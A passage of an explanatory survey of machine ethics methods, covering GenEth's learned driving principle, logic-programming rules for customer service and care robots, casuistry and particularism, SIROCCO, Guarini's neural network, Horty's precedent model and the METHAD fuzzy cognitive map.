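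But the program detects only that something is missing, and a person has to decide what it is. A patient who doesn't answer has not refused anything, so the ethicist could have left out the interaction feature and given autonomy a lower score. That would also have removed the contradiction, and the program might then have learned to notify the overseer about a silent patient only when the medicine brings some benefit. Under the published principle, it always notifies the overseer when a patient is silent. The ethicist also can't tell from a contradiction whether a verdict was wrong, because adding a new feature can always remove the contradiction and leave a mistaken verdict in place.

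### Six driving cases

The longest worked example is a car that can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving his lane or about to hit something. The ethicist ends up with five features, each with a duty to maximise it: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The table lists the differentials in that order, and its last column shows which clauses of the final principle cover each case.

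| Case | Right action | Positive case | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave him in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 5 |
| 2. The driver keeps drifting out of his lane, with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave him in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) | 3 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay, and a vehicle close behind will hit him | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) | 2, 3 |
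| 5. The driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | 4 |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | 3 |

After case 1, the program needs only one condition, Δautonomy ≥ −1. The reverse of case 2 is a negative case, but it meets this condition because it has +2 on autonomy and −2 on staying in lane. The program therefore adds Δlane ≥ −1 to the clause. Case 2 has −2 on autonomy and still fails the clause, so the program adds a second clause, Δlane ≥ 1. An action is now preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative, or if it is at most 1 point worse than the alternative on both staying in lane and autonomy.

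Case 3 introduces the speed limit and harm to people as features, but it doesn't change the rule, because the first clause already covers the case and neither clause covers its reverse.

Case 4 does force a change. The driver cannot change lanes, and taking control presumably means driving into the hay instead of braking. The ethicist needs wider scales for both collisions and harm to express what is at stake. The reverse of the case, leaving the driver to brake, scores +2 on autonomy and 0 on staying in lane, so it would pass the first clause. The program excludes it by adding Δharm ≥ −3 to that clause, where harm now means the duty to prevent harm to people. To cover the case itself, the program adds a third clause, Δcollision ≥ 1.

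With all six cases, GenEth produces this principle:

1. Δlane ≥ 1
2. Δcollision ≥ 1
3. Δharm ≥ 1
4. Δspeed limit ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1
5. Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed limit ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1

Clause 4 lets the car take control from a reckless driver but not from the driver on his way to hospital. Taking control from the second driver would raise the score for the speed limit by 2 but lower the score for preventing harm by 2, and the clause allows that score to fall by at most 1. Clause 5 leaves a driver in control when doing so would not much lower the score for any of the other duties it mentions.

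The principle is complete and consistent, as Anderson and Anderson report. Their text assigns case 1 to clause 4 and case 5 to clause 5, but it has these swapped. Case 1 fails clause 4 because its value for the speed limit is 0, and case 5 fails clause 5 because its value for autonomy is −2.

Clause 2 also depends on the search more than on the verdicts. No training case needs it, since the bale of hay case also satisfies clause 3. When the program first processed that case, a minimum of 1 on either collisions or harm would have covered it, and the search selected collisions. The later case of the person in the road required a clause about harm, but the program kept the clause about collisions.

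The minimum of −1 for the speed limit in clause 5 is also stricter than the printed cases require, because −3 would exclude the same negative cases. The difference matters when a driver is only slightly over the speed limit, a situation the Andersons later used as a test question. Suppose taking control improves the speed limit score by 2 and lowers the autonomy score by 2. Clause 4 then favours taking control, and clause 5 does not favour leaving the driver alone. With a minimum of −3, clause 5 would favour leaving the driver alone, so the principle would rank each action above the other, as it already does for some other pairs of actions.

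The scores are open to question. Striking the person in the road receives −1 for preventing harm, while braking in front of the vehicle behind receives −2. Both differences are large enough to satisfy clause 3, so the scoring doesn't change any answer here. But if the car had to choose between these two kinds of accident, the scores would determine which one it should avoid.

Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine the principle, and did not claim that six cases are enough for a real car. They also used GenEth for medication reminders, search and rescue, and deciding whether to reconsider a patient's refusal of treatment. They checked the results with their Ethical Turing Test, which compares a system's choices in dilemmas with those of ethicists. The extended journal article, *GenEth* (2018), keeps the central claim that explicit principles, drawn from a consensus of ethicists,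 should guide autonomous systems.

### Why the Andersons kept to logical rules

Other methods can also learn from judged cases, but Anderson and Anderson preferred ILP, mainly because its clauses provide explanations. A system can show which clause applied, as MedEthEx does, and trace that clause to the judged cases behind it. A driver who asks why the car took over could learn that clause 1 applied and that it came from the verdict on the drifting driver. Anderson and Anderson also thought ILP better suited than statistical methods to a field with few agreed cases.

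A support vector machine is a statistical method that draws a boundary between two classes of examples. It can capture relations between duties that fixed weights cannot, but its answers come with almost no explanation. Researchers can extract rules from the finished model, but according to Anderson and Anderson, those rules may overlap or leave gaps, or the extraction may use up training cases that the method needs.

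A decision tree sorts examples through a series of questions and is much easier to read. Anderson and Anderson built one from the six driving cases and found that its rule covered fewer untested cases than GenEth's principle and was less clear, but they gave no figures for the comparison. Wider coverage also carries a risk, because a loose clause can give the wrong answer in an untested case.

Case-based reasoning compares a new case with stored ones. The Andersons rejected it because it does not distil the cases into a statement of which features are ethically relevant and how they relate. Their objection is more about what they wanted from a method than about accuracy, and people who doubt that such a statement exists would not accept it.

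The Andersons also considered an objection to their lists of numbers. J. Ross Quinlan, who developed a well-known method for decision trees, had pointed out that such lists confine a program to a fixed set of attributes and rules about them. They replied that GenEth's set is not fixed, since it adds and removes features and scales depending on the cases, and that ethical principles do not seem to need anything more complex. They treated time and probability as affecting a feature's value, which is worked out before the principle is applied. They left open whether a clause should carry a degree of certainty, perhaps based on how many ethicists agreed with the cases behind it.

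### Rules for customer service

Some researchers kept the logical rules but dropped the numbers. From 2019, the computer scientists Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi applied ILP to companies' codes of conduct. A typical code promises that all correspondence will be "easy to understand, professional and accurate", which gives an employee little guidance on what to write in a particular reply. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, they set out to learn the rules that connect such general promises to particular replies, using judged conversations with customers.

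The rules are written in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a rule can apply by default unless the program has contrary information. This suits ethical rules, which usually have exceptions. Each learned rule defines when a single answer to a customer is unethical, whereas MedEthEx and GenEth rank two actions.

In their first example, a customer asks about a product, and the employee says that it is environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the question. The trainer marks this answer as unethical because it uses a sensitive slogan to attract the customer. From this answer, two more unethical ones and two acceptable ones, an ILP program called XHAIL took 1.7 seconds on a laptop to learn that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is not relevant.

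Four of the five answers are placeholders with names such as "xxx". All three unethical answers use a slogan that is both sensitive and irrelevant, and the two acceptable answers use no slogan of either kind, so a rule against only sensitive slogans or only irrelevant ones would fit the examples just as well. The examples include no answer that mentions the environment to a customer who has asked about it. The published rule would accept that answer, as most people would, but a rule against all sensitive slogans would reject it.

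The program also learned that an employee should not pass one client's information to another without authorisation, and should not speak badly of a competitor. The competitor rule applies even when the criticism is true, for example that the other company uses substandard materials. If the materials were dangerous, an employee might have a strong reason to warn the customer. The learned rule has no exception for this, although answer set programming could express one if a trainer supplied the case.

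Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can grade duties from −2 to 2, and they consider their own approach more general. However, they describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum, the method that the MedEthEx team had rejected. Their own approach still relies heavily on the trainer, who has to decide whether a slogan is sensitive or relevant. Dyoub and colleagues also give the program a list of the conditions that a rule may contain. GenEth, by contrast, detects when its list is too short and prompts for an addition.

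XHAIL has to learn everything again from the full set of examples whenever a new one arrives, and it slows down badly as the set grows. The team therefore turned to ILED, a program that revises its existing rules as examples come in. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, illustrate this with a chatbot that answers questions about products. These are the first five of its six steps:

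| Step | The answer to the customer | Verdict | An answer is unethical if … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | it is an answer at all |
| 2 | Makes a claim that evidence supports | Acceptable | no evidence supports it |
| 3 | Says that customers will become fat without the product, which exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | (no change) |
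| 4 | Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Acceptable | no evidence supports it, or it spreads a false belief |
| 5 | Does neither | Acceptable | (no change) |

The first rule classifies every answer as unethical because the program has processed only one example and starts, like GenEth, with the most general rule. The second example causes the program to add a condition.

The later steps do not quite fit together as printed. The third answer comes with no information about evidence. If missing information counts as a lack of evidence, the rule from step 2 covers this answer, but it also classifies the acceptable answers in steps 4 and 5 as unacceptable. If missing information counts as unknown, the rule does not cover the third answer and should have changed at once. The mismatch may arise because the table leaves out some facts.

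The fourth verdict is also hard to reconcile with the team's own standard. They write that a company should not deliberately stir up fear or sadness to manipulate its customers, yet the trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions. The learned rules follow that verdict, so they permit an answer that exploits emotions as long as evidence supports it and it spreads no false belief.

The team called its data "a small set of examples" and left testing in real chats for later. *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics* (Lisi, 2020) likewise described the customer service work as preliminary tests with a couple of ILP programs. The examples show that ILP can produce and revise readable rules of this kind, but they don't show how often applying such rules to a real conversation would give the correct judgment.

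*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) makes the general case for readable rules, drawing on a standard that Donald Michie proposed in 1988. The most demanding form of that standard requires a learning program to be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data themselves. The paper cites an experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in which participants could not work out a relational concept from examples but could apply the definition an ILP program had found. This supports the claim that people can use learned rules, but it does not show that a learned ethical rule is right. Dyoub and colleagues wanted ethicists to approve any rules that a program generates.

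### Care robots and the turn to fuzzy rules

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) later applied the same method to an imagined care-home robot called Hal. Hal consults a human teacher whenever it meets a new kind of situation. In one case, a resident asks Hal to take insulin from another resident, Dave, and give it to her. The teacher points out that Dave may be diabetic too. From six judged examples, Hal learns that taking a person's insulin is unethical unless the person is known not to be diabetic.

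This rule makes good use of answer set programming, because it treats a lack of knowledge as a reason for caution. But it contains no condition about how urgently the other resident needs the insulin. That feature was not available to the program, and no example required it.

Hal learns a second rule from another six examples: it is unethical to help someone go out while that person has COVID-19. Later, a resident who tested positive two days earlier asks for help getting to the gym, and Hal refuses and explains why. The rule as written applies only if the person is infected during the outing, so Hal also needs to assume that someone who tested positive two days ago is still infected. Dyoub and colleagues said the shortage of training examples was a major challenge and planned to collect many more.

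By 2025, part of this work had moved away from learning. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) base decisions on the ethical risk of a situation, such as the risk of physical harm or loss of privacy. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, so a risk can be partly "medium" and partly "high". The program combines these degrees into a level of risk and chooses an action to match. This approach restores the graded judgements that the customer-service rules lacked.

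Dyoub and Lisi's main advance is in checking the rules. They translate the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows how the conclusion of one rule feeds into the conditions of the next, and illustrate the approach with a dilemma about a patient. A program can search the diagram for gaps, contradictions, loops and duplicate rules, but it can't determine which of two conflicting rules is ethically mistaken. The design allows for learning rules from data where data exist, but in the implemented version human experts write all of them.

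*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reviews fuzzy approaches to machine ethics and finds that most remain conceptual or only assess risks. It reports that nobody has yet fully implemented and validated a fuzzy system that makes ethical decisions.

The programme still includes work on learning from cases. In *Towards practical ethics for AI*, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026) review about two decades of machine ethics and suggest that moral norms could emerge from reasoning about particular situations and change over time. They propose a modular framework for deriving practical rules from experience and illustrate it with a couple of medical case studies.

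## The view that settled cases should guide new ones without a general rule

MedEthEx, GenEth and the customer-service programs all turn verdicts into rules. Some philosophers and computer scientists consider this step unnecessary or even mistaken. They think people should decide a new case by comparing it with settled cases.

The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part and that no theory can deal fully with every particular case. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests calling him the "forefather" of particularism. Aristotle also thought that general laws sometimes give the wrong result and need correcting to fit the facts. He compared this to the way builders on Lesbos bent a soft lead ruler to the shape of a stone.

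### Casuistry

In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry, the practice of reasoning from settled cases. They did so partly because of what they had seen in the 1970s on a US national commission that drew up recommendations on medical research with human subjects. Its members came from different religious and philosophical backgrounds, yet they usually agreed on which research was acceptable but disagreed about why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain of judgements about cases than of the principles that are supposed to support them.

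A casuist starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that hardly anyone disputes the answer, and then considers cases that differ from it in some circumstance, such as who is acting, why, or by what means. The further a case is from the paradigm, the less certain the answer. In the refused-treatment dilemma, the antibiotic case could be a paradigm for accepting a refusal and the facial growth case a paradigm for trying again. If a new patient refused surgery on religious grounds but had converted only last month, while depressed, a casuist would ask whether the new belief is more like the first patient's long-standing faith or the second patient's depression.

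Casuistry flourished among Catholic theologians from about 1550 to 1650, until Blaise Pascal ridiculed it as a way of excusing almost anything. Jonsen and Toulmin replied that he had attacked the abuse of the method, not the method itself. A harder problem is telling which resemblances between cases matter, since any two cases resemble each other in countless ways. In practice, casuists attach a short maxim to each paradigm case, for example that a competent adult may refuse treatment. They therefore use generalisations, but they use the cases to decide how widely each one applies.

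### A feature that changes sides

Particularists go further than casuists and hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, because the same feature can count differently in different cases. The best-known defender of this view is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy. According to *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021), he holds that there are no general moral principles, and that acting morally doesn't mean applying principles to cases or being a person who has them.

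Dancy gives pleasure as one example. If an action would give people pleasure, that usually counts in its favour, but the pleasure that crowds would take in public executions counts against a government's plan to hold them.

If a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, the learned principles of MedEthEx and GenEth rest on a false assumption. Their clauses set only minimums for the duty differentials, so scoring higher on a duty can never make an action worse. A program with a duty to maximise pleasure would treat a crowd's enjoyment of an execution as a reason to carry it out. Ross's theory avoids this particular result only if one describes the duty more carefully.

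Defenders of principles reply that such examples show only that someone chose the wrong principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with killing in self-defence, where "killing is wrong" gives the wrong answer but "killing is wrong except in self-defence" gives the right one. Similarly, one could replace pleasure with innocent pleasure, which always counts in favour of an act. GenEth lets an ethicist make this kind of refinement by adding a feature.

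The particularist can answer that the list of exceptions may never end. The principle could also become empty. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out that if "murder" simply means wrongful killing, even a particularist can accept that murder is always wrong. That claim does not help us decide which killings are wrong. A principle about "innocent pleasure" could be empty in the same way if we can tell which pleasures are innocent only by first deciding whether they count in favour of an action.

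In 1990, the American philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a more disciplined way to adjust principles, which he called specification. When two norms conflict, at least one of them is narrowed by adding details about when, how or by whom it should be followed. Anything that satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original. For example, "respect patients' autonomy" might become "respect patients' autonomy by accepting a refusal that is fully autonomous". Richardson required the new norm to fit well with one's other norms, which makes specification a form of reflective equilibrium.

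Specification explains how people can keep general principles and still respond to the details of a case, but it doesn't determine which norm to narrow. To resolve the same conflict, one doctor could narrow the duty to prevent harm so that it excludes cases of fully autonomous refusal, while another could narrow the duty to respect refusals so that it excludes cases of severe harm. The rule learned in MedEthEx amounts to a specification of three duties, and four verdicts determined where they were narrowed.

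### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Bruce McLaren wrote two programs that compare cases without learning a principle from them. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes the earlier one, which takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists their similarities and differences.

The program Truth-Teller compares two cases about whether to tell the truth by sorting the reasons into those that apply to both cases, those that apply more strongly to one, and those that apply to only one. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to tell a patient a frightening diagnosis, and a man selling a used car is deciding whether to tell the buyer about a hidden fault. In both cases, the listener needs the truth to make a decision. The doctor has a stronger reason to be honest than the seller because of her professional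 duty to the patient, but only she has to consider the distress that the truth may cause. The program needs a store of knowledge about roles, relationships and reasons, and people have to describe each dilemma in the terms used there.

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO (2003), had a much larger set of real cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the American body that publishes a code of ethics for engineers, set up a Board of Ethical Review in 1954. The board's seven licensed engineers give opinions on how the code applies to particular situations. The NSPE says the board has now issued more than 650 opinions.

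In one of the board's cases, tenants are suing the owner of an apartment building over defects that make it unpleasant to live in. The owner's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect the building, and he finds structural faults that put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer tells him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he does. One provision of the code requires engineers to protect clients' confidential information, while another requires them to put public safety first. The board concluded that the engineer should have reported the danger.

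The answer can't be deduced from the code alone, because terms such as "public safety" are too abstract. McLaren studied hundreds of the board's opinions and concluded that the board gives its principles meaning by using them. He called such principles extensionally defined. An extensional definition lists the things a term covers, rather than stating the conditions they must meet, as an intensional definition does. The provision on public safety gets its meaning from the cases in which the board has applied it and from the facts that mattered in each one.

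A user of SIROCCO describes a new case as a sequence of events in a restricted vocabulary. The program searches for past cases with similar events, then compares the most promising ones in detail, including the order of events. Past opinions connect each provision with particular facts, for example that an engineer discovered a danger, a client asked for silence and the engineer complied. If the new case contains a similar sequence, SIROCCO suggests the provision and the past case. It gives no verdict, so the user has to weigh safety against confidentiality.

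McLaren tested whether the links between provisions and facts help to predict which provisions and past cases are relevant to a new problem. The full program performed better than both a version without access to these links and a program that searched the full text of the opinions.

This result supports McLaren's view that the board's past applications of a provision contain information that the provision's wording lacks. It does not show that the board's opinions are right, or that engineers who use SIROCCO make better decisions. Researchers have since rebuilt this kind of retrieval with large language models, which can extract the facts of a case from ordinary text. Their system found more of the precedents that boards had cited than a search for similar passages did.

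The Andersons rejected case-based reasoning because it does not produce a statement of which features matter. SIROCCO partly meets this objection, since it can identify the facts that connected a provision to an earlier case. But it cannot produce a general statement of how the provisions relate, and McLaren did not think one existed for the board's principles.

### Guarini's network and the need to revise verdicts

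Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without principles. A neural network adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until its outputs match a set of examples, and nobody writes a rule into it. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion in 2006 with a network that classified cases of killing and allowing to die as morally acceptable or unacceptable.

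Each case briefly described one person killing another or allowing another to die, along with a motive or a consequence, such as self-defence, revenge or the relief of extreme suffering. Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which processes a description one element at a time and retains a trace of the earlier elements. After he trained it on cases with known verdicts, it gave plausible answers for many descriptions outside the training set.

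Guarini took this as evidence that some classification is possible without consulting explicit principles. But people also change their minds about cases, which he thought particularism has more trouble explaining. One way to challenge a verdict is to find a contrast case, which is as similar as possible to the original except for one difference. For example, suppose someone thinks it is permissible to allow a stranger to die to escape a great burden, but wrong to kill the stranger for the same reason. A critic could argue that killing and allowing to die are morally equivalent when the motive and the result are the same. To answer the critic, they must say whether the difference between killing and allowing to die matters, and check what their answer implies in other cases.

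Guarini argued that principles best explain this kind of reclassification. He meant contributory principles, which are much like Ross's prima facie duties: they specify that a feature counts for or against an action, but not what to do overall. The trained network cannot reconsider its own verdicts in this way. Someone has to decide which verdicts to change and then retrain it.

In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini focused on contributory standards that are surveyable, meaning short and simple enough for people to state and examine. Analogies depend on degrees of similarity, and he doubted that Dancy's particularism could explain them. He suggested that a surveyable standard can state one respect in which two cases are alike. A later study examined how a trained network arranged its cases by similarity. Contributory standards helped make sense of the arrangement, while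 a fully holistic interpretation, on which no feature has a stable role, ran into difficulties.

The evidence from the networks is limited because Guarini chose the features and the verdicts. If the person supplying the verdicts already thinks that killing counts against an action, a network trained on those verdicts will probably show a similar pattern. His argument about reclassification is stronger because it does not depend on how the network works. A particularist could still reply that a contrast case only draws attention to a feature in one situation and proves nothing about others.

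### How a precedent binds later decisions

Courts in common-law countries have long had to respect past decisions while remaining free to respond to new facts. The philosopher John Horty has developed a precise account of how they do this. Horty (2025) argues that people reason the same way outside the law, and gives a family as an example.

Two parents agree to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, who is nine, asks to stay up and watch television. She has done her homework but has not finished her dinner. Her mother says yes because Emma is now nine. The next evening Max, who is twelve, asks his father the same thing. He hasn't done his homework or finished his dinner, and his father says no. Max objects that, according to the precedent, children of nine and over may stay up.

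On a common view in legal theory, the father may narrow the mother's rule by adding "unless they have not done their homework". Any change he makes must narrow the rule and still give the original answer in Emma's case. He could not limit the rule to children who have finished their dinner, because Emma had not finished hers.

Horty reaches the same results without making rules the source of the constraint. In his reason model, a decision gives the reason behind it priority over the opposing considerations in that case, and a new decision only has to avoid contradicting the priorities already in place. Emma's case established that her age outweighs an unfinished dinner. It did not establish that age outweighs unfinished homework, so the father is free to decide Max's case either way.

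Suppose a case contains a set of factors, each of which favours one of two outcomes. A decision-maker chooses an outcome and cites a reason *U*, which consists of one or more factors that favour that outcome. Let *O* be the set of all factors in the case that favour the other outcome. The decision ranks *U* above *O*. It also ranks any reason that contains *U* above any reason contained in *O*, since adding support or removing opposition cannot weaken the winning side. A new decision is permissible if its rankings, combined with those from earlier decisions, never place each of two reasons above the other.

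As a result, the outcome of a precedent must follow in every case that includes the precedent's reason and has no additional factors against that outcome. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) expresses this in logical form.

A stricter version, the a fortiori model, requires the new case to be at least as strong for the winning side in every respect. In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), this roughly means that the new case must contain all the factors that supported the earlier outcome and no further factors against it. The a fortiori model is a special case of the reason model in which the reason *U* always consists of every factor in the outcome's favour.

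### A refused-treatment precedent

Two MedEthEx training cases show how this works. In the virus case, the doctor should accept a refusal that is not fully autonomous, even though the medicine would bring some benefit, so respecting such a refusal outweighs some benefit. In the chemotherapy case, the patient's refusal is also not fully autonomous, but both some harm and some benefit are at stake, and the health worker should try again to change the patient's mind.

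The force of the chemotherapy precedent depends on the reason the experts give for it. In the case of the patient who refuses a tablet out of an irrational fear, some harm but no benefit is at stake.

| Reason for trying again in the chemotherapy case | Compatible with the virus case? | What follows for the patient who fears tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit alone | No, because the virus case ranks the refusal above some benefit | Nothing |
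| Harm alone | Yes | The health worker must try again |
| Harm and benefit together | Yes | The health worker may decide either way |

MedEthEx recommends trying again in the tablet case, but a different rule that fits the same four verdicts would mean accepting the refusal. On the precedent model, the verdicts lack the experts' reasons, and they settle the tablet case only if the experts say that harm alone was enough in the chemotherapy case. On the a fortiori model, none of the four training cases settles the tablet case.

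Suppose that another patient is exactly like the one with cancer, except that the health worker promised him yesterday not to raise the subject again. The promise is an additional factor in favour of accepting the refusal, so the chemotherapy precedent does not bind, whichever reason the experts gave. If the health worker keeps her promise and accepts the refusal, her decision becomes a precedent that ranks the refusal and the promise together above the harm and the benefit. MedEthEx, which does not include a duty to keep promises, would recommend trying again. However, the precedent model has this advantage only if someone records the promise, because a program that receives just the harm, the benefit and the refusal will treat the two patients as identical.

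The order of decisions also matters. If the chemotherapy case had come first and the experts had cited benefit alone, their decision would have established that some benefit outranks a refusal like that of the patient with the virus. The doctor would then have had to keep pressing him, contrary to the experts' actual verdict. A badly chosen reason can therefore do harm for a long time unless someone has the authority to overrule it.

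MedEthEx also distinguishes some harm from severe harm, which the plain model, in which factors are either present or absent, does not. Horty extends his account to features that come in degrees, but finds that the obvious extension creates a new difficulty and that the ranking of reasons needs refinement for such features.

### Where the precedent model meets objections

A particularist would reject a central assumption of this model. Its precedents avoid a fixed general rule, but they still require each factor always to favour the same side. That is why a case with more factors for an outcome counts as a stronger case for it. If the crowd's pleasure can be a reason for an action in one case and a reason against it in another, this comparison fails.

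*Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, describes a more permissive model that a group sketched at a 2023 seminar. The model assigns each feature a positive, negative or neutral direction separately for each person and issue, so pleasure could count in favour of a concert and against an execution. The drawback is that one can no longer infer that extra pleasure makes the next case stronger. The group also noted that the model handles only choices between two options and leaves out conditions that strengthen or weaken a reason without being reasons themselves.

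Reasoning from settled cases is closer to following rules than the contrast between the two approaches suggests. Horty proves that his reason model permits the same decisions as the common view that later courts may change earlier rules only by narrowing them. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* likewise reconciles the model with the traditional idea that precedents create rules, provided the rules are defeasible, meaning they can give way to exceptions. A precedent thus works much like a rule with an open list of exceptions, so a decision-maker can't treat the current list as complete.

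Another dispute concerns the level at which people should compare cases. "Not fully autonomous" is a conclusion drawn from more basic facts, such as false rumours in the virus case and denial of the diagnosis in the chemotherapy case. The virus precedent limits what the experts may say about chemotherapy if one compares the conclusions, but it may impose no limit if one compares only the basic facts, because rumours and denial are different factors. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty showed that the choice of level can create a constraint or remove one. Bench-Capon, in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, argues that the intermediate conclusions are invaluable for explaining outcomes but should not constrain them.

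Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which a court decides for the defendant, although an earlier case with more factors for the defendant and fewer against went to the plaintiff. A third case can then fall under both precedents, which require opposite outcomes. Courts can appeal to their hierarchy or the dates of the decisions to resolve the conflict. Two ethicists who disagree have no such hierarchy, so someone must give one of them the final word or leave the case open.

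### Building a machine's norms case by case

Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that designers could supply machines with norms in this way. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023), a later talk on the proposal, describes a method modelled on the common law and a possible application to a robot that looks after children. The norms develop one decision at a time. Many people can contribute, since each needs only to judge the case in front of them and stay consistent with earlier decisions. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* makes the same point about courts, which together produce a shared ranking of reasons that no single court has designed.

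Parents with such a robot would not need to write a complete set of household rules. They could settle Emma's case when it arises, and the robot could apply their decision to any later case that is at least as strong. It would have to ask them about Max's case. The published description presents the childminder as a possible application and reports no trial with real families.

Other researchers have used Horty's logic of reasons in machines that learn by trial and error. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), default rules link facts to moral obligations, and a ranking settles conflicts between them. The rules limit the machine to actions it can justify by the reasons it recognises, and a human judge improves the rules through feedback on particular cases. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the same approach. It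 notes that in the simpler form of Horty's logic the ranking does not change with the context, which a particularist would not accept.

Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis lead AXAIS, a project that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that machines can use and explain. The Vienna research fund WWTF says the project should also make it possible to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as lawyers argue from cases.

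Language models have made it possible to work with precedents in ordinary prose. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes a collection of judged cases to complement a written list of principles for a model to follow. Experts name the details that matter in an initial case, such as a person's age, and a language model writes variants that change those details. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes a procedure where a person or a model retrieves past cases, selects the ones that apply and bases a judgement on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that it is hard to predict how a model will apply an abstract principle to a new case, and that a set of related cases might guide it more closely. However, a language model can still misjudge which details make a retrieved precedent relevant, whereas in Horty's model one can prove that a precedent requires an outcome.

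### Caution and its price

This approach appeals to a doctor or patient who wants to challenge a decision because the argument leads back to a concrete case. A health worker who tries again can point to an earlier patient who had no more at stake, whose refusal was no more open to doubt, and for whom the experts supported a second attempt. A critic can dispute the earlier verdict or name a difference between the two patients. A clause in a learned principle also traces back to a training case, but it extends the verdict to weaker cases, which the precedent model does not do.

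The drawback of this approach is that it leaves some cases open, and how many depends heavily on which cases the experts have judged. With five possible factors on each side, there are 1,024 combinations. If a single factor prevails over all five opposing factors, that precedent settles every combination that includes the winning factor, which is half of them. But if all five factors on one side are present, none opposes them, and the experts cite all five as their reason, the precedent settles only that one combination. Experts are most likely to agree on clear cases like this, but such cases are almost useless as precedents. The antibiotic case is valuable because the experts agreed on it even though severe harm and great benefit were at stake on the other side.

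When no binding precedent exists, someone has to make a fresh judgement, which then becomes a precedent. An adviser such as SIROCCO can leave that judgement to its user. The childminder has to find a parent to ask, and when a self-driving car is about to hit something, there is no time to consult anyone.

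## The view that judgement should be fitted first and put into words afterwards

Unlike a set of precedents, a model fitted to expert verdicts gives an answer in every case. People who favour this approach think real cases have too many features for a short rule, so they would fit the model first and look for a principle in it later, if at all. The coding in MedEthEx allowed only 18 possible cases, whereas 20 features with only two values each would allow more than a million.

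Meier and colleagues, ethicists and engineers at the Technical University of Munich, designed METHAD, which uses 20 features, to advise on whether a medical treatment should go ahead. They thought logical rules were too crude for this because such rules allow only true and false. That objection is not quite fair to the Andersons, whose clauses use degrees of harm and benefit. The team also objected that rules covering every factor in a typical ethics discussion would form a long and convoluted list. This is more convincing, since GenEth already needed five clauses for six driving cases.

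The team also ruled out deep neural networks because they need very large sets of examples and people usually cannot tell what their internal parts represent.

### How a fuzzy cognitive map reaches a recommendation

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram of 21 nodes joined by 54 arrows. Each node stands for something that people can name, such as the patient's capacity to consent or the principle of autonomy, and holds a value between 0 and 1. Each arrow has a weight. A positive weight means that more of one thing leads to more of the other, as when greater capacity to consent increases the value for autonomy. A negative weight means that it leads to less, as when a loss of quality of life reduces the value for nonmaleficence.

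To update a node, the program multiplies the value of each node that points to it by the weight of the connecting arrow, then adds up the results. An S-shaped function, commonly 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), converts the sum *x* into a number between 0 and 1. The program updates every node this way and repeats the process until the values settle. One node holds the recommendation, which runs from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

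An example with invented numbers shows how the weights work. Suppose only two nodes affect the recommendation. Medical benefit has a value of 0.9 and a weight of +2, and the patient's refusal has a value of 0.9 and a weight of −4. The sum is 1.8 − 3.6 = −1.8, which the function converts into 0.14, so the advice is not to treat. If doubts about the patient's capacity lower the value of the refusal to 0.3, the sum becomes 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, which the function converts into 0.65, so the advice is to treat.

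In a map, the effect of two factors together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, because the map has intermediate nodes and the S-shaped function flattens out at both ends. This distinguishes it from the similar-looking method of fixed weights, which cannot reproduce the four MedEthEx verdicts.

### Turning three principles into questions

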